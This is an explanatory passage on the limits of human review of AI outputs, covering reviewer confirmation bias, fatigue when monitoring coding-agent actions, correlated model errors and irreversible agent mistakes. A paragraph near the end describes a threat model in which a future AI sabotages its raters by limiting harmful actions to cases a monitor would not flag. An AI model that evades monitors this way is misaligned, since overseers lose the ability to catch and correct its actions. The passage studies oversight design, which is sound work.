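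The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist. Even those without the assistant caught eight of the 11 most serious defects they were given, and those with it caught nine of 11, so the evidence that it helps catch serious errors is weak. The evidence that it saves time is stronger. In the invented example, a 26% saving would free about 930 minutes a day, enough for 155 random audits.

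### When reviewers already know the AI's answer

More time doesn't always help a reviewer who has seen the AI's conclusion. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to each answer 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from an early version of GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

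The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had a list of AI-generated questions to look into. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time.

Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours checking and did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. Since they corrected some of the AI's mistakes, they must have rejected at least as many of its right answers. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation.

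In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot instead of searching the web. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone. Reading arguments for both possible answers first made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall.

DeepMind's raters probably did better because they judged only the sentences on which the AI was less accurate than they were, and because the most useful display didn't show them the AI's verdict. Recchia's participants checked everything and knew the verdict before they started. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which reason matters more. Recchia and colleagues (2026) caution in the published version that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

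Reviewers can also put in less effort when they believe the AI is rarely wrong. Lijo gave an AI reviewer 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions stated the true rate, no errors got through. When they put the rate at 3%, the reviewer usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment didn't involve people, and the instructions spelled out the cost of checking and of missing an error. Still, it suggests that random audits could also be used to give reviewers an accurate error rate.

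### Sending reviewers fewer cases

The budget model so far assumes that reviewers judge their last case as accurately as their first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. An AI system scored the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, most chosen to be hard to judge. Actions above a set score went to the reviewer, and the rest went ahead automatically.

In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%. Other versions start the decline after 10 or 50 cases.

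| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe in every version, because reviewing harmless actions tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on data from real people. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but they blocked about 17% at the start, not 100%.

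In the invented example, each of the eight reviewers gets 75 flags a day. If this kind of fatigue set in after 25 cases, at Turan's rate, they would correct about 85 errors instead of 126. If the monitor dropped its 280 weakest flags, and 40% of the remaining 320 were right, each reviewer would have 40 cases and 11 minutes for each. Together they would then correct about 108 errors.

If reviewers can take the riskiest cases first, extra escalations do less harm, because reviewers get to the weak flags only after the important cases are done. A developer who has to approve commands as they come up can't reorder them, so cutting unnecessary prompts matters most in that setting.

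### Where the comparison with appeals breaks down

Courts and benefit agencies learn of some errors because wronged people appeal. When an AI agent overwrites the wrong file, the file's owner may not notice for months, and until then no one appeals. The Los Angeles debt cases are similar, because only 6% of defendants respond. Without appeals, coverage depends on monitors, audits and people who happen to notice errors.

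AI errors are also more likely to be correlated, because thousands of copies of one model can all make the same mistake, whereas thousands of disability examiners make different ones. A monitor built on a similar model may miss that mistake too. Suppose a second automated check misses 20% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, it will catch 80% of what the first one let through, but if both tend to miss the same errors, it may catch almost none of them. In the DeepMind study, people helped because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences.

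Errors that share a cause can arrive all at once. An average of 1,000 a day could mean a few hundred on most days and 20,000 on the day after a bad update, which would overwhelm a team with no spare hours. Audits of the old model also provide little evidence about a new one, so the count of clean cases has to start again after a major change. But fixing a shared cause removes many errors at once.

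An examiner's mistakes don't usually depend on which files a judge will open. Jain and colleagues warn, however, that a future AI might deliberately sabotage the people or systems that rate it. If it could predict what a monitor flags, it could limit its harmful actions to cases that wouldn't be flagged. Random audits would be harder to avoid, but they would need to be large to catch rare harmful actions.

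Finally, review often comes too late to help. An agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant the missing money but can't undo the wait, and nobody can take back a leaked password. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people need to supervise agents during their work, partly because some of the agents' mistakes are irreversible. Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in AI research can end up in a trained model, and removing it means retraining the model.

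The budget model counts errors, so it treats them all as equally bad. To account for harm, the company can rank cases by their chance of being wrong multiplied by the damage that review could still prevent. An action with a 1% chance of being wrong and 100 times the usual damage then ranks above an ordinary flagged case with a 30% chance, but only if a reviewer sees it before the agent acts.
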